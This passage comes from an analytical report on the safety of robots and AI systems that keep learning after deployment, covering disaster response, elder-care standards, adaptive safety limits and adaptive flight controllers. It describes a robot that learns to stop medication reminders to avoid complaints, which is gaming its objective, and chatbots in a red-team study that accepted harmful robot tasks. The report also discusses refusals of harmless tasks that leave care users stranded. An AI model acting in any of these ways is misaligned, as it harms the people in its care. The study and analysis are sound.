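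Article 46 postpones the assessment and requires no other test in the meantime. An authority could let rescuers use an untested triage program after an earthquake, and the basic provision applies equally to a frozen program and one that keeps learning. If the program learned from the first hundred casualties, the version in the field would no longer match the version under assessment. The authority could require the maker to freeze the program as a condition of permission, which would do little harm in an emergency that lasts only a few days.

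### Damage assessment after the 2024 hurricanes

During Hurricanes Debby and Helene, a team from Texas A&M University used a neural network to assess building damage in drone photographs taken by a Florida response team. Manzini and colleagues describe it as the first system of its kind to operate in federally declared disasters. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than the experts on the scene could examine.

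The researchers trained the network on six disasters and tested it on four others to see how well it worked on unfamiliar ones. The network sorted buildings into five classes of damage. They scored it by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. The network scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. That is not good enough to use unchecked, and the researchers inspected every result before sending it to emergency managers. During the two hurricanes, the network assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

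Most of the trouble came from conditions at the disaster. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, report that responders at Dekle Beach in Florida had to send photographs over a weak connection. To avoid a long delay, they reduced the resolution until each pixel covered 25.3 cm of ground, compared with 1.65 cm at another site. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-size photographs, 82.6% of the damage labels changed.

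Shrinking the pictures was a reasonable decision by people under pressure, and it took the network far outside the conditions it had learned from. Leaving adaptation to people therefore does not keep a frozen system within its tested range. Someone also has to know what the range is. Here the researchers did, but they were working remotely, so the safeguard was not really the people on the scene. (The total of 415 buildings appears to include Dekle Beach, in which case some of those assessments never reached anyone who could use them.)

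The network also relied on existing maps of building outlines, which did not line up with the photographs. After the drone teams had left, the researchers corrected 46 outlines at Dekle Beach by making 13 adjustments by hand, which changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages measure how often two sets of results disagreed, not how many labels were wrong.

Other changes were simpler. The researchers first supplied their results as digital maps, but the only mapping specialist available to the drone operation during Debby was soon overloaded. Emergency managers asked for spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses, so the researchers added them.

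Data typically took about a day to reach the researchers and the network ran for only 18 minutes, so a faster network would have made almost no difference to the delay. The researchers recommend taking a computer into the field with the drone team, which would avoid sending the pictures. It would also remove the remote experts from the process, so the results would go unchecked unless the field team learned to check them itself.

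### The DARPA Triage Challenge

In the Triage Challenge, robots look for volunteers and manikins with simulated injuries and report their condition. Conditions became harder over the three years. Smith (2025), in *DARPA Triage Challenge Names DART, MSAI as Top Performers in Second-Year Event*, describes a simulated aircraft crash and a night ambush where smoke and darkness obscured the casualties. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) reports that one team's system worked stably on an open battlefield and in a convoy ambush, but technical problems in an aircraft crash scenario left too little data for a full analysis.

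That system combines readings from several sensors into a probability for each injury, which is a way of adapting to a casualty without changing any weights. In an invented example, 20% of casualties are bleeding severely, and a camera detects 80% of those cases but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If the camera detects nothing, the probability that the casualty is bleeding severely is

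(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

Now suppose that smoke halves the camera's detection rate to 40%. The probability after a negative reading should then be

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

If neither the software nor the operator allows for the smoke, the system will still report 5%. An operator who can see the smoke could correct the detection rate, but would need to know how much the smoke affects it.

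The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Writing for the University of Maryland, Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* that the university's team won $1.5 million with drones and three robot dogs. The robots colour-coded each casualty by urgency on the medics' tablets, and the medics decided whom to treat first. The team's leader credited its repeated field tests, including a mass-casualty exercise earlier that year. Much of the adaptation therefore happened in rehearsals, where a mistake could not hurt a real casualty.

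In the semi-final, two medics worked with the robots for 25 minutes in each of two scenarios, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*. One scenario simulated a tornado with 54 victims, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). The medics' combined 50 minutes allowed about 56 seconds per victim, including the time to get there. Both outlets, drawing on an Ars Technica report, say that RoboScout and its medics found all the casualties, while medics without robots found about half.

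This is good evidence that robots help medics find people. DARPA's director said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams, but a comparison with unaided medics cannot show whether the operators or the robots' software contributed more. The casualties were also actors, and DARPA's programme manager noted that the teams had trained their models mainly in simulated conditions and still had to test them on data from real trauma patients.

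RoboScout's operators controlled the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run, just below the limit for earning an autonomy bonus, so they may have wanted still more control. The reports describe no retraining of the models during the final, so adaptation on site came mostly from operators and medics.

The scoring may also have understated the harm some errors would do in a real emergency. In the tests that *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework* describes, a false report of severe bleeding earned zero points, the same as a missed case. With two medics and dozens of casualties, a false report could send half the medical team to the wrong person.

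### Operators' judgement and workload

The responders' strongest claim is that an operator judges risk better than a rule set in advance. This claim rests mainly on experience, because neither the hurricane deployments nor the Triage Challenge compared the two. The hurricane papers give it some support, since people stopped the bad results from Dekle Beach. But those people had built the system, and a fifteenfold loss of detail is much easier to notice than a wrong label on a sharp picture.

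The people who would use the system seemed less interested in such errors. The researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised that only one question was about the model's performance. Most wanted to know how its results would fit into their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. The practitioners may have assumed the researchers would keep checking the results, but Manzini and colleagues say relying on the research team for oversight is not sustainable.

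Checking by hand also takes time. At 30 seconds per building, a person would need about three and a half hours to check 415 buildings, compared with 18 minutes for the network. After a storm that damaged 20,000 buildings, checking them all would take about 167 hours. A crew would have to limit its checks to a sample or to the buildings where the network's confidence was lowest. Manzini and colleagues want future models to warn people when errors are likely.

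Operators face a similar problem when they control several robots. Suppose one person supervises three robots, and each needs manual control 40% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two need it at once is

1 − 0.6³ − 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² ≈ 35%

For about a third of the mission, at least one robot would be waiting for help. Adding operators solves this if the crew has enough trained people. Otherwise, the robots have to handle more of the terrain themselves, which strengthens the case for learning.

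NIST recommends recording the percentage of time an operator spends interacting with a robot as a rough measure of workload. But a robot that needs help for only 5% of a mission would score well even if it always asked at the worst moment, when the operator had no time to work out what was wrong.

### When the connection fails

The weak connections during the hurricanes mostly caused delays, because they were used to send pictures. An operator steering a robot by radio, however, loses control of it when the connection fails. If people are steering 40% of the time and outages occur at random, 40% of outages will start while someone is steering. The real share is probably higher, because a basement full of debris is both hard to drive through and bad for radio reception.

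A robot that loses radio contact has to follow rules that someone set beforehand. It could stop, but it might block a crew's only way out. It could retrace its path, but the rubble may have moved. It could also carry on searching, but nobody would be able to stop it. NIST encourages makers to build robots that return to radio range by themselves. ASTM's configuration standard, shown as current in ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Evaluating Response Robot Logistics* (2025), lists a robot's behaviour after losing communication among the safety features that testers should document. This helps people know what the robot will do, but that behaviour may still be wrong for a particular building.

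This is a serious objection to relying on people alone, because the operator's judgement is unavailable in some of the most dangerous moments. The best reply is that a crew can agree on limits for these periods before each mission. For example, an incident commander might let a robot search alone for five minutes, at no more than 0.2 m/s and without touching debris or people, before it turns back. In that time it can travel at most

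0.2 × 300 = 60 m

The crew then knows how much of the building the robot could be moving through, and the robot needs enough battery to travel the same distance back. If rescuers are working 20 m away, the commander can cut the time to one minute, which limits the robot to 12 m. The numbers suit this building and crew, but they are fixed once the robot goes in.

A timer and a speed cap are also easy to test. A tester can switch off the radio on a practice course and see whether the robot stays within its limits. As with a run-time guard, the limits must be in a part of the software that learning cannot change.

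The crew will not foresee everything. If the connection is down and the robot finds a survivor after four minutes, it could stay with her or return at once to report where she is. Returning is usually better, since nobody can receive its readings if it stays, but if the crew has not discussed this, the robot will do whatever its maker chose. The crew should also decide whether the robot may keep learning during an outage. It can extend its map with little risk, and may need the map to find its way out. Letting it change how it drives is harder to defend when nobody can see the change or intervene.

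## Can the safety limits be written down in advance? The test of elder care

The limits a rescue crew sets for a robot that loses radio contact can fit on a card, because they are times and speeds. The other approaches also depend on written limits, such as the pass marks in a change plan. In elder care, a robot may work beside the same person for years, and much of the harm it can do involves neither speed nor force. For example, it might film a woman undressed or tell her daughter something she wanted to keep private.

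### Speed, force and distance

The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 and is now revising. The draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), was open to a vote until November 2024. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and its status page still showed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026.

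The draft has clauses on speed, force, stability and where a robot may operate. To decide how reliable a safety function must be, the maker estimates how likely a hazardous event is, how severe the injury could be and whether the person could avoid it. The draft also has a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions" but no heading on learning. The maker of a robot that learns therefore faces much the same task as the maker of one that does not.

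But learning can put the maker's risk estimates out of date. A robot that learns to approach its user more often is more likely to collide with them. Changes in the user can also make the estimates wrong. After a week in bed with influenza, the woman with the walking robot may no longer be able to step out of its way, so a safety function that was reliable enough before her illness may no longer be sufficient. ISO also defines a "low-power" wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. A powered leg brace could stop meeting that definition just because its wearer has grown weaker.

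For the distance between people and machines, the draft refers to an older standard that uses the speed at which parts of the body approach a machine. A footnote tells makers to consider whether such figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Suppose that a robot needs half a second to stop and travels 0.2 m in that time. If someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, it must start braking when they are

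1.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 m

apart. For a woman who shuffles at 0.4 m/s, 0.4 m is enough. A robot that has learned her pace could stay within reach of her hand, which is where she needs it. But if her grandson runs into the room at 3 m/s, the robot needs 1.7 m. It can adapt the distance to her only if it can reliably tell who is nearby.

A single force limit also cannot suit every kind of contact. If a 50 kg woman's legs give way, an arm that holds her up may have to carry about 490 newtons (50 × 9.8). The same force against her ribs in a narrow corridor could injure her, but a limit low enough to make every push harmless would leave the arm too weak to support her. The designer needs one limit for holding her and a lower one for other contact, and the robot has to recognise which applies.

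A second standard covers how well a robot does its job. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in January 2025 as IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment*. "AAL" stands for active assisted living, and the robots' jobs include monitoring, communication and help with moving about. The standard has headings on the person's level of independence and on personalised information, but none on learning after installation. It also explicitly excludes safety. The German edition, DIN's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), lists certification among the standard's uses, so a family could mistake a certificate of performance for a certificate of safety.

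### Machine, medical device or consumer product

Both standards exclude medical robots. Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker claims for it, so two robots with identical parts can come under different rules.

If the maker advertises the walking robot as company on walks and help with the shopping, it is a service robot, and in Europe the Machinery Regulation applies. If the maker claims it rehabilitates stroke patients, it is probably a medical device. A tabletop device that only chats may be just a consumer product. ISO's draft covers a robot with several intended uses if at least one is in scope, so a robot that both carries laundry and treats patients may have to satisfy two sets of rules.

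The classification affects how the robot may learn. An American maker of a medical robot can ask the FDA to approve a change plan. A European maker of a non-medical robot needs an outside assessment if a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour". Makers can to some extent choose the classification by how they describe the robot in a brochure. This is partly reasonable, because people rely on such claims. A patient whose doctor prescribed a reminder service may stop using her pill box, while someone who bought the service as a convenience may keep using hers.

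But learning can give a robot a purpose that nobody claimed. After a year of walks with its user, a robot might learn that she slows down two days before she falls ill. If it starts warning her family, it is doing something close to diagnosis. The FDA's patient monitor that learned to predict emergencies raised the same problem, but its maker had trained the new version and knew what it could do, whereas the maker of a robot that learns this in one home may never find out.

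The general standards offer little guidance on some of the riskiest work. The revised ISO 13482 has no requirements for transporting people, and the committee removed the old clauses on robots that carry them. ISO is also drafting common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, but the draft excludes lifting people. The maker of a robot that lifts someone out of bed would have to look elsewhere, most likely to the rules for medical devices.

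### Limits that depend on the person

Suppose a robot folds a woman's walking frame and puts it against the wall. If she asked for this, the robot has cleared the floor for her, but if she didn't, it has left her stranded in her chair. The speed and force are the same either way, and only her consent differs. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reports that many wheelchair users compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs. It concludes that a robot should take away a mobility aid only if the person gives permission or the context guarantees it.

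A designer can write that rule in one sentence and apply it to every robot, but it is hard for a robot to tell whose frame it is, how far she can reach and whether a nod meant yes. If a robot handled her frame ten times a day and wrongly believed it had permission 1% of the time, it would take the frame away without permission about once every ten days. An engineer can test a force cap on a bench, but can offer only statistical evidence, drawn from people's gestures and speech, that a robot will follow this rule.

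Privacy preferences vary more from person to person. Falls in the bathroom are dangerous, but that is where most people least want a camera. One woman may accept a camera that only a nurse can view, another may accept it only after a first fall, and a third may prefer to risk lying on the floor for an hour. A maker can ban bathroom cameras everywhere or have the robot ask each resident. Asking is better for most people, but some will forget that they agreed, so the robot has to ask again at sensible intervals.

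A robot can also insult people in ways its designers did not think to forbid. Azeem and colleagues asked two language models which facial expression a robot should show to various people. For most descriptions the models chose happiness or something similar, but Mistral 7B chose sadness for an "old" or "elderly" person. The other model, GPT-3.5, nearly always chose to ask a non-disabled person rather than a disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the disability. A robot that looks sad whenever an old woman comes in, and never asks for her help, insults her without causing any injury that a safety engineer would record.

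The right to take risks conflicts most directly with a safety limit. Suppose that a woman likes to go down two steps to her garden every day, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious fall each time. Over a year the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)³⁶⁵ ≈ 17%

A robot that minimised falls would try to keep her indoors. She may think the garden is worth the risk while her daughter disagrees, and no one can tell from the 17% who is right. It seems reasonable to leave the choice to her, because she bears most of the risk. The case for this is weaker if dementia keeps her from understanding the danger, or if a carer could be hurt trying to catch her.

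### A robot that gives fewer reminders

Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take her tablets, 14 doses a week. She takes 90% of the doses when reminded and 60% when not. The reminders annoy her, and she complains about half of them. The robot's maker wants it to suit its user, so the software learns to avoid whatever she complains about.

The robot avoids complaints about reminders by no longer giving them. Her complaints fall from seven a week to none, but the doses she takes also fall, from 12.6 to 8.4. The robot has adapted to her preference and failed in its purpose. A guard on force, speed and distance would not have stopped it, because skipping reminders breaks none of those limits.

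The maker could include her health in what the robot tries to achieve, for example with the score

doses taken − c × complaints

where c is the number of doses that one avoided complaint is worth. Each reminder adds 0.3 doses and 0.5 complaints, so reminding raises the score only if c is below 0.6. At c = 0.5 the robot reminds her every time, and at c = 0.7 it never does. A small change in a number that an engineer picked decides whether she gets any reminders at all.

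A complaint can also have several meanings. She may dislike being interrupted during the news, so the robot should wait half an hour. She may have decided that the tablets are not worth the side effects, which she is entitled to do, but then she needs to talk to her doctor. Or she may have forgotten what the tablets are for. The robot hears much the same words each time, but adapting without involving anyone else is clearly right only in the first case.

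A minimum of two reminders a day would not work as a global limit, since some residents take no medicine. The maker can instead specify in advance who decides. The robot could change the wording, the volume, and the time within the hour the doctor allows. It could drop a prescribed reminder only after the woman and her doctor, or someone she has chosen, agree. This keeps her in charge without letting the robot drop a reminder just because it irritates her.

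It is unclear which rules would require this. IEC's performance standard covers reminders and emergency alarms but excludes safety, while ISO's standard excludes medical devices. Medical rules probably apply if the maker claims the robot improves treatment, but if it sells the robot as a household helper, a missed dose may count only as poor service.

A short trial could easily miss the problem. Suppose 30 residents try the robot for two weeks, and the missed doses raise each resident's chance of going to hospital by two percentage points a month. The expected number of extra admissions is 30 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the researchers would probably see none. Complaints would disappear, and users would probably report being satisfied in a questionnaire. To catch the failure, the researchers would have to count doses taken and include a comparison group whose robots did not learn.

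### Harmful instructions to a language model

Robots that accept spoken requests face a wider range of such hazards, because a person can ask for almost anything. Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it would control a robot with arms and receive accurate descriptions of the scene. Each chatbot then rated a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, once for difficulty alone and once for both difficulty and acceptability.

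| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user. It was also the only one that Copilot accepted. The request contained no threat or insult, and moving an object into a corner looks like tidying. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task labelled "sexual predation" but accepted taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. The chatbots seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to the consequences of the action.

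These tests involved no robot and only one run of each condition. The models are nearly three years old, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. The mobility aid is still a good test case because the harm depends on permission, which the request doesn't mention, and a system has to notice that omission to pass.

The researchers judge a system unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, as an engineer would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in a small sample. They count the refusal of a harmless task as safe. Counting refusals this way works for a robot that tidies an office, but in a home, a robot that refuses to fetch a wheelchair because it can't confirm permission may leave its user unable to reach the toilet. A test for care robots should therefore count harmful refusals as unsafe too.

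### When two rules conflict

Even good rules can conflict in a particular situation. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, argue that neither training nor careful rule-writing can remove all such conflicts in advance. In one of their naval examples, an unmanned ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard, and it has limited fuel for a search.

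In 1,000 simulated cases, a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting home gave good average results. But in some cases the ship saw the sailor and then turned back. Most people would regard that as abandoning him, although they would accept giving up a search that had found nobody. A policy that never left a sailor once the ship had spotted him did nearly as well on average. (The researchers did not survey anyone about this and relied on published work about the duty to rescue.)

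A similar problem arises in a care home when a robot taking one resident her evening tablets passes another who is lying on the floor. Software that weighed average delays might finish the delivery first. A designer who thinks of this case can add a rule that the robot stays with anyone who has fallen until a person arrives. But if two residents fall at opposite ends of the corridor, ranking the rules does not help, because the same rule applies to both. The same difficulty occurs in another scenario by Jones and colleagues, in which pirates attack four merchant vessels at once. The robot needs facts about the two residents, such as who is bleeding, and a way to weigh those facts.

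This supports writing rules for the conflicts a designer can foresee and having the robot call someone about the rest. A care home usually has staff on duty at night, but in the home of a woman who lives alone, the robot may have only a phone number to call.

### Limits that adapt

Some researchers conclude that the limits should adapt. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) keeps broad goals fixed, such as avoiding collisions, but lets the detailed limits beneath them change. Its method, LILAC+, estimates present conditions and predicts how they will change. If it predicts dense traffic, for example, it increases the gap a car must keep. It also tightens the limits when conditions seem likely to change faster than the system can adapt.

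A third mechanism turns a total safety budget into a limit for the next step. Leaving out a small constant, the limit is

τ = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1))

where B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left and R the predicted risk. The ratio ρ compares the speed of change with the system's ability to adapt, and α and β are weights. With a budget of 10, 100 steps left and no special risk, the system may incur a cost of 0.1 in the next step. If αR rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.05.

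Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a driving simulator in which a car merges onto a motorway. Over 30 runs in changing conditions, the average number of safety violations was 165.10 with no limits, 4.76 with fixed limits and 1.55 with adaptive ones. Fixed limits alone therefore achieved most of the reduction. Compared with fixed limits, adaptive ones cut violations by about two-thirds and reduced the reward for driving well by 8%. They also left slightly less clearance around the car, so the benefit did not come from always keeping further away.

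The software read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, but a care robot would have no reliable readout of how frail or confused its user is on a given day. The budget also suits people less well than traffic, because it would allow a robot that had been gentle all week to be rougher on Sunday. If 20 steps pass without any cost, the basic limit rises from 10/100 = 0.1 to 10/80 = 0.125.

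*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail for software agents that learns from reported mistakes. The paper argues that nobody can fully specify local privacy rules and users' expectations before deployment. The guardrail is a language model that allows or refuses each action. Its weights stay fixed and only its memory changes, as with the agent that kept notes about bed 4. Users report wrong decisions, and at the end of each day a larger model turns the reports into general rules, which the guardrail can consult the next day. Where similar cases have had different right answers, the system adds narrower rules.

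To avoid learning too much from one complaint, the system estimates how reliable each general rule is and uses a cautious lower figure. After s reports that support a rule and none against it, this figure is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 0.549 after four reports and 0.607 after five. The researchers set the threshold at 0.55, so the guardrail starts using such a rule after the fifth report. The narrower rules don't have to pass this test.

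Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety cases. The guardrail's macro F1 score rose from 0.818 without learning to 0.962 with it. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported answers at random, the score was 0.917 with the reliability test and 0.854 without it.

But an annoyed resident's errors are consistent, not random. If she reports every medication reminder as a mistake, her five reports all agree, and the rule against reminders passes. The researchers acknowledge that users may "report preferences as safety concerns", but their noise test does not cover this. They also gave the system a report on every mistake in the simulated stream, whereas a resident may never learn that her robot shared something it should have kept private.

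### Only tighter, or within an outer bound

The obvious objection to a safety limit that learns is that it is no longer fixed. If an assessor approves a cap of 80 newtons and the software can later raise it to 120, the approval is useless. Misleading evidence can also distort both what the system learns and the limit meant to constrain it, so the two fail together. LiSA has this weakness because its original guardrail decides alone only when no learned rule applies. A learned rule can therefore lead it to allow something it would once have refused.

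One answer is to allow limits to be tightened but never loosened. The approved cap then stays valid because any new limit falls within it. For the same reason, a drone's guard can safely use a wind estimate that may lengthen the stopping distance but never shorten it. A less strict version allows loosening but requires more evidence for it than for tightening. Kim and colleagues allow separate thresholds for rules that permit an action and rules that refuse it. If the threshold for permission were 0.8, a permissive rule would need 13 unanimous reports instead of five. They offer this as an option and do not claim to have shown that it controls the balance between wrongly permitting actions and wrongly refusing them.

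Limits that only tighten can eventually make a robot useless. If a robot starts with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and lowers it by 5% after every alarm, its top speed is 0.29 m/s after 20 alarms, even if all were false. Someone must be able to reset the limit. Tightening also works only if one direction is always safer, which isn't true of many limits in care. Holding an older woman with less force protects her ribs but may let her fall. Fewer reminders mean missed doses, but a reminder after she has already taken her tablets may lead her to take them twice.

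The other reply is to let the limit move both ways inside an outer bound that learning cannot change. Because the bound has two sides, this works for limits that have no safe direction. Before approving the range, the assessor has to be satisfied that every value in it is acceptable. For reminders, the doctor and the woman could agree on an earliest time, a latest time and a maximum number, and the robot could learn what suits her within them.

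A limit that is safe for every old person may be too strict for a robot to help most of them, so the robot probably needs two limits. The maker could set an absolute maximum of 150 newtons for ordinary contact, and a physiotherapist could reduce it to 80 for one particular woman (both figures are illustrative). The robot would then learn how much force to use within her limit. That limit reflects the physiotherapist's judgement of her body on the day of the visit. If she breaks a rib two months later, the robot could stay within the limit and still press too hard until someone lowers it.

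## Does learning in service beat a fixed system? Evidence from aircraft and field robots

Writing limits for a learning robot is worthwhile only if the robot does better than a well-designed fixed one would. Aircraft provide some of the oldest evidence. NASA flew a self-adjusting controller on a rocket plane in the 1960s and a neural network on an F-15 about four decades later. Both programmes also included flights without the adaptation.

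### How engineers manage without learning

If a controller's gain (how hard it reacts to an error) is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high the aircraft overcorrects and oscillates. Moving a control surface also has more effect in dense, fast air than in thin air, so what matters is the product

loop gain = controller gain × effectiveness of the control surface

Suppose an aircraft flies acceptably with a loop gain anywhere between 1 and 4. If the effectiveness of its controls varies by no more than a factor of four, one fixed setting is enough. Robust control means choosing a fixed controller that works across a declared range of conditions. The drawback is that the controller must always suit the worst case. For example, the doubled gain in Spiller and colleagues' formula would apply even when nothing has broken.

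If effectiveness varies by a factor of 100, no single setting will work. Engineers can then use gain scheduling, in which they prepare several settings and the controller switches among them according to measured speed and altitude. In the example, four settings, each covering a factor of 4, would be enough because together they cover a factor of 4⁴ = 256. Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, traces both gain scheduling and self-adjusting controllers to the 1950s, when autopilots had to work over a wide range of altitudes and speeds. A schedule changes the controller's behaviour without learning anything, so an assessor can test every setting before approval. But it responds only to what it measures, so an aircraft that has lost half its tail at 300 knots gets the same setting as an intact one at that speed.

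Robot designers often use a third method, training in simulation under many conditions. They vary the robot's mass, floor friction and motor strength from run to run, look for a policy that copes with all the variations, and then freeze it.

Engineers can also combine a fixed design with a learning one. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, use a gain schedule as the main controller and add a part that tunes itself to the remaining uncertainty. They prove that the aircraft's motion stays bounded as long as commands change slowly enough, and check the result in flight simulations. The proof may not apply after an aircraft loses part of a wing, because the pilot might then move the stick quickly.

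A fair test would therefore compare learning in service with the best of these alternatives, because a controller that engineers tuned only for the intact aircraft is much easier to beat.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It reached more than six times the speed of sound and climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. In two of the three X-15s that NASA and the US Air Force flew, the pilot selected the control system's gains. In the third, a controller called the MH-96 adjusted them automatically.

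The MH-96 adjusted three gains, which set how strongly it damped unwanted motion in pitch, roll and yaw. It raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold the gain there by keeping the oscillation below a set size. It didn't need to measure the air or identify why the aircraft's response had changed. This is a very limited form of in-service learning, since only three numbers change and engineers could write the rule on one page.

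NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) compares pilots' ratings of the adaptive MH-96 controller and fixed-gain controllers. The ratings hardly differed in most phases of flight. Both kinds of controller damped oscillations well enough in dense air, and pilots did not care that the MH-96 did so more consistently. The MH-96 was better in thin air. During re-entry, its higher gain removed most of the aircraft's oscillations before the forces on the aircraft built up, while aircraft with fixed-gain controllers were often still oscillating at that point.

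One X-15 pilot called the aircraft with the MH-96 "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But for flight outside the atmosphere, he credited automatic attitude hold, a control stick that commanded the rate of turn, and the stick's position, all of which a fixed-gain aircraft could also have. The stronger damping during re-entry did come from the self-adjusting gain, although a gain schedule with a high setting for thin air might have provided some of it.

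NASA's engineers also altered the aircraft's stability in a simulator. The MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after changes that made it impossible to control without assistance. The test compared the MH-96 only with no automatic damping, so it does not show that self-adjustment beat a fixed gain.

In flight, the gain often drifted from its intended value. Usually the pilot didn't notice, but once electrical noise drove it so low that he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move at no more than 26 degrees a second. They needed about 0.4 seconds to move ten degrees, so if the command reversed every 0.2 seconds, they never reached the commanded position and each correction came late. A large pitch command could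 use up all the available movement and leave none for roll. It also masked the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gain. The gain then rose when it should have fallen, which kept the aircraft oscillating.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the third X-15, flown by Major Michael Adams. A pod on the right wingtip carried a probe with a commercial motor that nobody had tested in high-altitude conditions.

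The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, and for nearly three minutes the disturbance spread through the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. While he rocked the wings for an experiment, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He had switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode, but his later control movements suggest that he read it as if it were in normal mode. Ground controllers could see that their data had become erratic, but they kept telling him he looked "real good".

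At 10:34:01 Adams said he was in a spin. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. After three turns it came out of the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

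Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident, and that loads from the oscillation of the MH-96, the adaptive controller, then destroyed the aircraft. They trace the accident to managers who did not require environmental tests of experimental equipment, and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. They list the MH-96 among the contributing factors because engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain, and because its design let its own failure interfere with the pilot's control.

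The researchers think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control.

A later review analysed the oscillation using describing-function analysis, a classical technique that predicts when certain nonlinear systems will oscillate (NASA, 2015). Orr, who worked on the review, said that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case. This matters for any approval that rests mainly on simulated flights, because simulations cover only the combinations of events that someone thinks to test.

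A fixed-gain X-15 carrying the same probe would have suffered the same arcing and the same silence from the ground. It could not have raised its own gain to a dangerous level, though the fixed-gain controller had its own trouble with vibration of the tail. The accident count cannot settle the matter. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96, and had one fatal accident. If every flight had been equally risky, the chance of that accident falling on the self-adjusting aircraft would still have been

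65 / 199 ≈ 33%

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crews have flown with these systems, so the low number of fatal accidents is limited evidence that they are safe.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the conditions of the 1967 X-15 accident, and a newer adaptive controller recovered the aircraft. This suggests that the fault lay in the MH-96's design rather than in adaptation itself. However, the new controller's designers knew what had gone wrong in 1967, and the next accident will probably be different.

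### An F-15 with a frozen tail surface

The NF-15B's neural networks adjusted far more than three gains. They could also create new links between the controls, for example by feeding roll into pitch commands. To test them, engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail in flight. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching and a lot of unwanted roll.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and anything below 4 counts as satisfactory. Both gave a 2 for holding a precise position with no failure. The table shows their ratings for the same task after the tail froze, as reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes. The angle is the frozen tail's offset from its normal position.

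| Pilot and offset | Failure, no adaptation | Failure, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| A, −2° | 3 | 2 |
| A, −4° | 3 | 3 |
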